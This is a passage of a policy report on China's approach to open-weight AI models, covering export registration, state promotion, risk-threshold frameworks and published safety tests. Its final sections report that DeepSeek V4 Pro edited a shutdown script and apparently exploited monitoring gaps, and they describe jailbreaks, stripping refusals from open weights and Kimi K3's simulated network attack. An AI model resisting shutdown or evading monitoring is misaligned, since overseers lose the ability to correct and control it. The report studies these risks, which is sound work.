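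The government had considered stricter rules. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that in July 2026 the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, and that the proposals then included open-weight models. The spokesperson said in October that the ministry had fully considered the views of major companies.

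### Registration in the meantime

Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and they must do so until the revised list takes effect. The requirement covers selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, transferring control of the technology's owner to a foreign party, and any other case the ministry specifies. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

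An open-source licence permits people everywhere to use a model, so it could count as licensing for use abroad. But the registration form hardly suits such a release, because a company has to identify the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, and a publisher of free weights knows only the price. The public-domain exemption would apply once the weights are online, but a company must register before the export.

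Companies have to decide for themselves whether they need to register, according to 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026), though they can ask the ministries for advice. For a new model, this may mean predicting whether it will rank among the world's ten best before anyone outside the company has tested it.

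## State support for open weights: from the AI Plus plan to Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

The Chinese government promotes open-source AI as national policy, but its main policy statements contain little about the misuse of open models. On 26 August 2025 the State Council published the AI Plus plan, which calls for more open-source AI. Twenty days later, TC260 warned in Framework 2.0 that criminals could use open models to train "malicious" ones. Both the support and the warnings grew stronger in 2026, when Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July and TC260 described in September how open models lose their safeguards.

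### What the official texts ask for

The AI Plus plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), aims to bring AI into almost every industry. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Free models that factories and hospitals can run themselves would make these targets cheaper to reach, though the State Council does not make that argument.

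One item of the plan covers a "thriving open-source ecosystem". The State Council supports communities in which developers share models, tools and datasets, and wants a system for measuring and rewarding their contributions. It encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and academics' appraisals. Elsewhere in the plan, it calls AI an international public good and proposes making it "open-source and accessible", partly to help poorer countries.

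The AI Plus plan's item on safety covers opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. It calls for monitoring, early warning and graded management of risks, but does not mention open models. The State Council addressed the plan to every province and ministry, so although it isn't a regulation, it probably carries much more weight with officials than a TC260 framework.

Shanghai's government followed with numerical targets in *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), its plan for open source. By 2027 the city wants one or two open-source communities of international standing, 100 companies that make money from open source, more than 200 high-quality projects and over 3 million developers. It offers vouchers for computing power and supports platforms that open overseas sites. The targets give the officials responsible for meeting them good reason to welcome more open-source releases.

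The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), written for foreign readers, comes closer to connecting openness with safety. China presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a month before AI Plus. Point 5 calls for "secure, reliable open-source platforms", a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Such guidelines could apply to the websites that host altered models, which China's binding rules on AI services do not cover. The same point limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, so a government could follow the plan and still withhold a dangerous model.

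Point 10 proposes systems for tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Like the end-use tracing in Framework 1.0, these would not reach a criminal's private copy of a model.

Xi himself endorsed open source on 17 July 2026, at the next year's conference. His speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), offered four "observations" on AI. On innovation, he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". On security, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. He did not connect the two passages, although open models make malicious use harder to stop.

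Specialists paid as much attention to the speech's wording on safety as to its line on open source. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Xi emphasized "inherent and secondary" risks, terms that resemble TC260's classes of risk. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes that he also spoke of "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Neither she nor Lu treats the speech as proof that policy has changed.

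Webster warns against reading the speech as an unqualified endorsement of open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before today's language models existed. It now covers open weights but also keeps its older, broader sense of sharing technology. Xi's pairing of openness with control also follows a formula he has used since 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security is the precondition of development.

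Xi also used the speech to urge countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a criticism of American export controls. China would expose itself to the same criticism if it stopped foreigners from downloading its open models on security grounds.

On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan covers eight areas, including open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

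### How widely people use Chinese open models

People and companies around the world have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to China's industry ministry. The figure appears in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It is a poor measure of the number of users, because a company's servers may download the same file many times.

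Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies, give a better idea of actual use. People's Daily reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) there in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, and led the ranking for the 29th week in a row. That total may include some closed models, but seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were both Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

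Requests through OpenRouter go to models on a provider's servers, where the provider can still filter them. The copies people run on their own machines matter most for safeguard tampering, but nobody can measure their use.

ModelScope, China's largest website for open models, offered more than 70,000 models and reported 16 million developers in July 2025. By April 2026 it had more than 170,000 models and 25 million users, according to ModelScope's *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (2026). Alibaba, a leading publisher of open models, founded the site with a committee of the China Computer Federation.

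Chinese open models have become much stronger. DeepSeek published the weights of V4, and Z.AI published those of GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. Programmers praised it as the first Chinese open model reliable enough for daily work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, according to the translator's introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In November, Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *People's Daily* calls the largest open-source model in the world.

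Organisations in China and abroad build on these models. AI Singapore, a national programme, worked with Alibaba to adapt a Qwen model to the languages of Southeast Asia. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, trained an open model on data from its production lines, and the resulting system finds tiny defects and plans repairs. Both organisations find the models useful because they have the right to alter them. A general ban on altering open models would therefore defeat much of the purpose of promoting them, and any rule against removing safeguards has to allow ordinary adaptation.

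The People's Daily article does not mention misuse or safeguards, although it appeared ten weeks after Framework 3.0. It does quote Wang Jingtao, the CAC deputy director who also chairs TC260, about tokens, which he regards as a key indicator of AI activity and of how deeply industry uses the technology.

### Why openness suits China

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that China was not as far behind the United States in AI as most people had thought. Webster suspects that many Chinese officials were surprised too. DeepSeek became famous because anyone could try its model, and other start-ups saw that an open release could help them attract investors and talent. Foreign developers who build on Chinese technology may also think better of China, and those who use Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services.

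A shortage of chips strengthens the case for open weights. A company needs chips both to train new models and to serve its customers. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so serving a popular closed model could leave too few for training. If the company publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware or pay someone else to run it, so the model can reach many more people than its developer could serve.

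Wide use may help Chinese developers improve. A US congressional advisory body said open-source AI gives China a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" despite the chip controls, according to China Economic Review's *US advisory says China’s open-source AI threatens US lead*. The body cited low prices and the data returned from factories, logistics networks and robots. However, developers benefit from that data only if someone returns it, so they learn nothing from copies that run offline.

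Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies, which charge high prices for access to closed ones. Webster suggests that Chinese leaders may welcome this as an answer to the chip controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese open models have become popular in many developing countries because they offer a good balance of price and performance. In June 2026 the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. A company in Brazil or Kenya could keep using a model it had already downloaded despite such an order.

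Chinese commentators also defend openness on principle. In a commentary published by Huanqiu, Wang Yuanfeng writes that Americans treat AI data as "new oil" while China treats it as water. In his account, American companies build closed models to protect an absolute advantage, while China's open approach lets more industries and researchers benefit.

In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the same policy less charitably, as a rare chance for China to make the world depend on its technology while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives. Two years earlier, in Framework 1.0, TC260 had recommended open source as a remedy for China's own dependence on foreign suppliers. Both descriptions can be right, but open weights create a fairly weak dependence, because China cannot switch off a version that a foreign company already has, though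 it can withhold the next version, cloud services and technical help.

Companies do not always follow the government's preference for open weights. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed and offered it only through its API. Webster thinks its reasons were most likely commercial. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has the chips to serve customers itself. With Qwen 3.8, it resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models but, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run them. Schaefer expects companies to be more tempted to keep models closed as training costs rise. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, their reasons may be unrelated to misuse.

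These benefits help explain why the government promotes open weights despite having acknowledged their dangers. Downloads, goodwill and commercial success are visible now, and ministries can claim credit for them. The harm is harder to count and to trace to a particular model, and much of it may happen abroad.

### Does openness make models safer?

Supporters of open weights also make a safety argument. DeepSeek argues in its December 2026 policy that open distribution lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A university laboratory can test an open model for as long as it likes, look inside it and publish what it finds without the developer's permission. With a closed model, the laboratory sees only the answers, and the company can change the model during the study or close the laboratory's account.

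Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion into its systems. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. These academics need to study attacks to know what a model can do, and with an open model they can start without asking a provider for permission.

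Inspecting an open model is less useful for repairing it, because no correction reaches every copy, as TC260 acknowledged in Framework 3.0. If a university laboratory publishes a phrase that makes a popular open model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, honest users can switch to a corrected version, but the publication may help an attacker who keeps the old one.

Nobody can force users of ordinary open-source software to install a patch either, but people who run faulty web servers usually want the repair because they are the ones at risk. A criminal misusing an open model has no reason to install a safety fix. Inspection therefore mainly protects honest users and helps the developer make its next model safer.

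The objection applies less to local defence, because a hospital's security team can use a downloaded model whether or not anyone can patch the attacker's copy. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the sandbox it runs in. This advice is useful for the hospital's own agents, but it won't restrain an attacker, who will give his agent every permission it can use.

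Fu Hongyu, Jia Kai and Peng Jingzhi make a more ambitious argument in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* (2026), an article in a Chinese e-government journal. They hold that open-sourcing AI has created no "incremental risk", meaning no danger that would not exist otherwise. They therefore argue that regulators should stop controlling open-source AI as a separate category and instead look for added risk, balance interests and share responsibility among the many parties involved.

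Measuring incremental risk is sensible. If criminals can already download five models that write good phishing emails, a sixth changes very little. But the first open model with a new ability adds whatever harm that ability makes possible. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so they are the most likely to release such a model. The claim that openness has added no risk so far may be defensible, but it doesn't show that the next Kimi or DeepSeek model will add none.

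Fu and Peng were members of Alibaba's research institute when they helped write an earlier study with Jia, *Open-Source AI* (Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The study includes a survey of 1,136 people active in Chinese open-source AI. The team recruited them in July 2025, partly through ModelScope's home page, so the sample probably leans towards people who like open models.

Even these respondents had doubts about safety. Sixty-one per cent thought that openness sometimes or greatly helped safety, while more than 70% backed each of the other five possible benefits in the survey, such as faster innovation. Unknown security risks were the most commonly chosen obstacle to using open-source AI, at 37%. Better control of security risks was a reason to choose a closed model for 43% of respondents, and a reason to choose an open one for 32%.

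The answers show that people who use and build open models in China are less sure of the safety argument than of the economic one. They do not measure how dangerous open models are, and many respondents may have been thinking of leaks or faulty software instead of crime. The study recommends that the community take the security risks of open source seriously, mainly through self-governance and cooperation.

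Other Chinese scholars have started by looking at who misuses AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and international criminal gangs. The collection followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. Its introduction describes how to balance innovation with preventing such misuse as an important question for policymakers everywhere. One essay covers terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and another covers domestic ways to reduce the risk.

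### Could Beijing change its mind?

Webster argues that the government has not decided how to balance open models against security. He expects it to restrict releases only if it sees risks that outweigh the benefits and that it cannot reduce by other means. The dispute is about what might persuade officials that such risks exist.

Many observers expect political dissent to do so, because a dissident could run an open model without the censorship that applies to Chinese chatbots. Webster considers this unlikely. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience still has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. Someone could retrain a small model on a laptop to write banned slogans, but the model would do little to help get them past the censors.

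He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. A criminal or hostile group might use a Chinese open model against China's own power grid or banks. If such a model caused a disaster abroad, China's reputation might suffer from recriminations like those over Covid. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and restricted access to selected organisations. A Chinese model of similar ability would test the government's support for open releases more than any model has so far.

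Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thinks the government may well decide against such a release. He told Shen that as open models come close to posing the cyber and biological risks that Mythos does, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

Webster is less sure that ability alone would be decisive. China was already vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage before language models existed, and its defenders can use the new tools too. The people who found vulnerabilities with Mythos were skilled specialists with access to Anthropic's computing power. An open release would change much only if some group had the skill, the resources and the wish to attack China, and lacked only a better model. He leaves open whether such a group exists.

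His argument seems stronger for today's models than for later ones. The more work an agent can do alone, the less skill its user needs. TC260 makes this point in Framework 3.0 when it warns that attackers can give instructions in ordinary language. Computing power remains an obstacle, though a gang can rent or steal it. If users continue to need less skill, the combination of conditions Webster describes will become easier to meet, and his position will move closer to Witzke's.

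Biological or chemical weapons could also change officials' minds. Webster imagines a proof of concept, preferably in a laboratory, that gets the leaders' attention. He adds that they might then require companies to filter training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests, and decide that this was enough for China. Of the two, only data filtering would offer much protection with an open model.

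The government may also believe that it has time. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that the Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Beijing could watch what happened, then block the next Chinese release or require specific precautions.

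This reasoning has a gap regarding misuse. The best American models are closed, so their developers can monitor customers and strengthen filters when something goes wrong. Chinese officials may learn from American experience that a model can attack a power grid, but not what happens when thousands of strangers have that model without safeguards. The plan also fails if the lag shrinks to a few weeks, or if officials recognise the danger only after a Chinese company has published the weights.

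In the month before 8 July 2026, the commerce ministry had already discussed with AI companies limiting overseas access to AI models, including open ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions. The limits might apply only to future models. Officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. NDRC officials attended the meetings, and within weeks the NDRC issued its plan to promote open source abroad.

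One proposal would have stopped foreigners from downloading the weights of the strongest models but let them use the models online. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* attributes this account to the *Financial Times*. Such a ban would be hard to enforce if Chinese users could still download the weights, because a single person could upload them to a foreign website. It would also not stop a Chinese criminal from using a model to attack a Chinese hospital. To prevent misuse, a developer would have to withhold the weights from everyone.

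Chinese legal experts went further at a roundtable in May, proposing three levels of control, according to a summary in a Supreme People's Court journal cited by Reuters. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay closed or be released only within China. Unlike the rules now in force, this system would require someone to examine a model's dangers before publication. It remains a proposal, and releasing models only within China has the same weakness as the ban on foreign downloads.

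Observers disagree about the motive for the talks. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington already exercises with American companies. Arcesati finds it unclear whether officials fear what the models might do or the loss of valuable know-how. According to reporters' sources, the talks have covered leaks, foreign funding and training data, which suggests more concern about know-how. In DigiChina's collection, Schaefer nevertheless expects Xi's attention to safety to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

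Semafor notes that restrictions could also undermine Beijing's diplomatic offer of open models as a development tool for lower-income countries. Xi made a similar offer nine days after the Reuters report, promising developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and help with AI applications.

So far the government has chosen to register open releases rather than prohibit them. Its draft export controls of October 2026 offer automatic licences for open-source releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

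In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting the supply of open models continue while making clear that it can shut it off. Registration gives officials advance notice of a release and a chance to object. To use that chance to prevent misuse, they would need to know what the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

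## Red lines and safety tests: the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and government evaluators

Researchers, rather than regulators, have written China's most detailed guidance on testing models without their safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs TC260's AI group, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI added a guide for open-weight models, recommending that developers try to turn their own models to harmful use before publishing them. All three documents are voluntary, and the main published tests of Chinese models in 2026 did not include such attempts.

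### Yellow lines and red lines

The framework builds on *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper that proposed two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A red line marks a risk nobody should accept. A yellow line comes earlier and marks the point where a model is getting close to a red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic tests, while those above it need stricter testing and protection. The paper presents yellow lines as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's, which also tie precautions to what a model can do.

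The two lines create green, yellow and red zones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives an example of a biological red line from the first version of the framework, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers use standard question sets (benchmarks) to see how close a model is to this line. WMDP-Bio covers knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench covers practical research tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

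A benchmark score cannot settle whether a model has crossed such a red line, because the line concerns what people can do with the model's help and the benchmark measures only its answers to test questions. A model may answer virology questions better than a graduate student and still be little help to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive. Someone also has to decide which score should count as a warning, and at a company that person may work for the team that wants to launch the model.

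Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models against the lines in the same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone too.

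The reassuring result on hacking was soon out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an updated report from February, reduced the number of areas to five but added 17 cyber scenarios. Five months later, British and American government testers watched a Chinese model complete a simulated attack on a company network.

Version 2.0 of the framework keeps the yellow and red lines. According to Tse and colleagues, it specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on identity checks for customers, limits on what passes through the API, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three require the developer to control users' access to the model. Version 2.0 therefore offers the least help with open-source releases, for which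 Chinese developers are best known, and the November guide is an attempt to fill that gap.

### Where to draw the line for a model that anyone can alter

In 2025 the laboratory judged a risk by three factors: the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the model's abilities. The guide by Tse and colleagues adds a fourth, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

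That is a sensible way to think about risk, but it is hard to apply to a model that anyone in the world can download. A developer in Beijing may know how well Chinese banks are protected but not how well clinics in Peru are. It could publish very little if it used the least resilient country as its standard, but using China would impose risks on foreigners it never considered. Tse and colleagues do not settle whose resilience should count.

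They are more specific about who might misuse a model, and distinguish four groups. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single powerful machine. Professional teams can rework the model and build agents around it. The best-equipped actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer. An open release is available to all four groups, while the provider of a closed service can turn some of these people away.

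Ordinary users can download models that a professional team has altered, so developers should find little reassurance in the fact that few terrorists or fraudsters know how to train a language model. The terrorists and criminal gangs discussed in the Tsinghua University essays on misuse may well get altered models this way.

For that reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most a capable outsider could do with the weights. The developer, or an auditor with full access, modifies a copy of the model to bring out its greatest ability in fields such as biology and hacking, then tests it. This gives a better estimate of the worst case than questioning the intact model, which shows only the minimum that the worst case might involve. The guide treats this test as necessary before an open release.

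The "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and a copy with them removed. The gap tends to widen as models get larger, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate it before training, when they can still choose a smaller model or different data. They also want new tests after any major change to the training data, the model's tools or how the company releases it.

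The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm | Publishes them with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protections by the developer and the websites that host the model | Delays or restricts release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or offering only an API |
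| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends release; if the weights are already public, only measures elsewhere in society remain |

A developer can't get a powerful model into the green zone by teaching it to refuse, because users can train refusals away fairly easily. The model must also be acceptable with its refusals removed, which in practice means it must lack the dangerous ability. Filtering the training data could keep some dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, but preventing hacking ability this way would be much harder.

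A second part of the guide could soften this standard considerably. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each model with existing tools and closed models to find its "marginal" risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them should get standard tests, and one that is well behind needs only simplified tests and industry self-governance.

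Comparing an open model with the best closed ones is a rather poor way to measure its danger to a hospital. A model well behind the latest American one can still be better at breaking into networks than any tool criminals now have, and the hospital's defences do not improve when better closed models come out. A closed model of equal ability also comes with filters and account bans, so it is less useful to a criminal than an open one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that small increases in risk may each look acceptable but add up over many releases. They advise developers to review the total from time to time.

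Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the guide's example of a yellow-zone approach. Citing dual-use risks, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders time to use the model and gave Z.AI a chance to reconsider publishing the weights. But the earlier restrictions no longer protect anyone now that the weights are public. Z.AI co-wrote the guide, so the guide's favourable account of the release is not independent.

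Once a model's weights are released, most of the remaining options for limiting misuse lie with the websites that host models. Framework 3.0, as cited by Tse and colleagues, recommends that developers and open-source communities draw up shared rules, tell users about the risks and duties that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. This helps explain the "red lines" for downloaders that state television mentioned in September, since the prohibitions would come at least partly from publishers and communities. But people who upload modified models do not reliably keep the original restrictions, so the prohibitions may not reach later users.

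### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to test their models for safety and to be more open about how they manage risks.

Commitments made in 2025 addressed misuse more directly than earlier ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that signatories were to study more closely how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in high-risk settings, which it interprets as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The clause covers both open and closed models, but it contains no promise to test a model with its refusals removed or to withhold weights found to be dangerous. A company could therefore honour it and still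 publish all its model weights.

DeepSeek's record shows that signing the original commitments could mean little at first. A year after those commitments, the company released V3.2 with open weights, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests without disclosing them, but outsiders could not tell, which is itself a problem because the company had promised more openness.

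DeepSeek was still doing badly in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three developers, DeepSeek of China, xAI of the United States and Mistral of France. Because the three came from different regions, the institute described inadequate safety as a global problem.

Developers had begun to change their practices by the autumn. GLM-5.3 was released in stages, and Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation, and in December it used red-line categories in its release policy. It is hard to know how much the commitments contributed to these changes, because the models had also become much more dangerous and both Beijing and foreign governments were paying closer attention.

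### Kimi K3 against a simulated company network

Moonshot at first offered Kimi K3 only as an online service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July 2026. Four days before that date, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither government could stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, but defenders could at least learn from the results what to expect.

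One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a known flaw, and the model tries to write a program that exploits it. The model gets partial credit for lesser results, such as crashing the software, and the most serious level is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, which the strongest closed models reached in about 20 tasks.

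The other part was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
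| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

A success rate of one in ten may be good enough for a criminal, who can try again or attack ten companies. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a deliberately built-in attack route.

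Kimi K3's safeguards did not affect these results, because they did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. The evaluators tested the American models with provider-side safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The published gap in ability between Kimi K3 and the American models is therefore real, but it is misleading about what an ordinary criminal could get from each.

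The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. However, its main conclusion fits a separate analysis by the UK institute, which found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the best closed ones had shrunk during the year (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. China's rules at the time did not require the company to show that anyone had tested them for this kind of risk.

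### DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, is the fullest public Chinese test of an open-weight model. It covers the August version of DeepSeek's leading model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

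The evaluators compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested it with and without additional guardrails in five areas: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In all five, its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models.

The model still had considerable abilities. Concordia AI found that it could help a user find and exploit security weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make some dual-use work easier, such as solving laboratory problems or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It showed substantial knowledge of chemistry, though other models did better on hazardous compounds and difficult reasoning.

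In 40% of the relevant cases, the model without guardrails rewrote a script meant to shut it down, compared with 12% with guardrails. In a typical test of this kind, the model is working through a task on a computer when it encounters a script on the same machine that will turn it off. The evaluators check whether it edits the script so that it can continue.

Resisting shutdown is a loss-of-control behaviour rather than misuse, because nobody in the test wants to cause harm and the model acts against the person in charge of it. A hospital that uses an agent to manage its computers has good reason to worry about this. But a model that always accepted shutdown could still write effective ransomware, so the 40% figure does not measure how much the model would help someone do so.

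The figure should be read with caution even as a measure of lost control. Concordia AI gave the same advice, and observed that the model often seemed to recognise this benchmark as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the script as a puzzle to solve. The behaviour is probably not a fluke, because Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety group, had found something similar a month earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions.

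The drop from 40% to 12% is also relevant to the November guide, which leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But someone who downloads the weights gets the model without DeepSeek's guardrails, and in Concordia AI's own test the model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without them. A single benchmark that the model may have recognised is weak evidence, but it suggests that the omission is worth reconsidering, particularly as more people run open models as agents.

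The jailbreak results bear more directly on misuse. When the evaluators used attacks that adapted to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In September 2025, NIST (2025) had reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Concordia AI found the August 2026 version substantially safer than its predecessor.

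### What the results imply for a stripped copy

Concordia AI's tests without guardrails are fairly close to what would happen if an honest company downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and added no filters. The evaluators worked through an API and did not retrain the model, so its safety training was still in place. The refusal rates they measured are therefore almost no help in predicting how a copy trained to comply would behave. Concordia AI's own guide, published in the same month, does call for tests on altered copies and full access to the weights.

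The ability scores are more useful. A criminal who removes a model's refusals mostly gains access to knowledge and skill the model already had, so a test of ability gives a rough idea of what he will get. However, a model may refuse a dangerous question it could have answered, and its score will then understate its ability. Concordia AI checked its logs for such refusals.

This complication hardly arises for Kimi K3, because it readily attacked the simulated network. Removing its safety training would presumably have changed the result very little, so one complete attack in ten is a reasonable estimate of what a copy without that training could do on that network. The estimate may be too low, because an owner could also train the model further on hacking or give it better tools, and the evaluators tested neither.

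The jailbreak results suggest something similar for DeepSeek. If persistent wording alone lowers the safety score by 40 to 65 points, the model's refusals are not much of an obstacle to an attacker with a private copy, who then has less to gain from retraining it than one might expect. The refusals still matter for people who ask once and give up, and for companies that want a well-behaved assistant.

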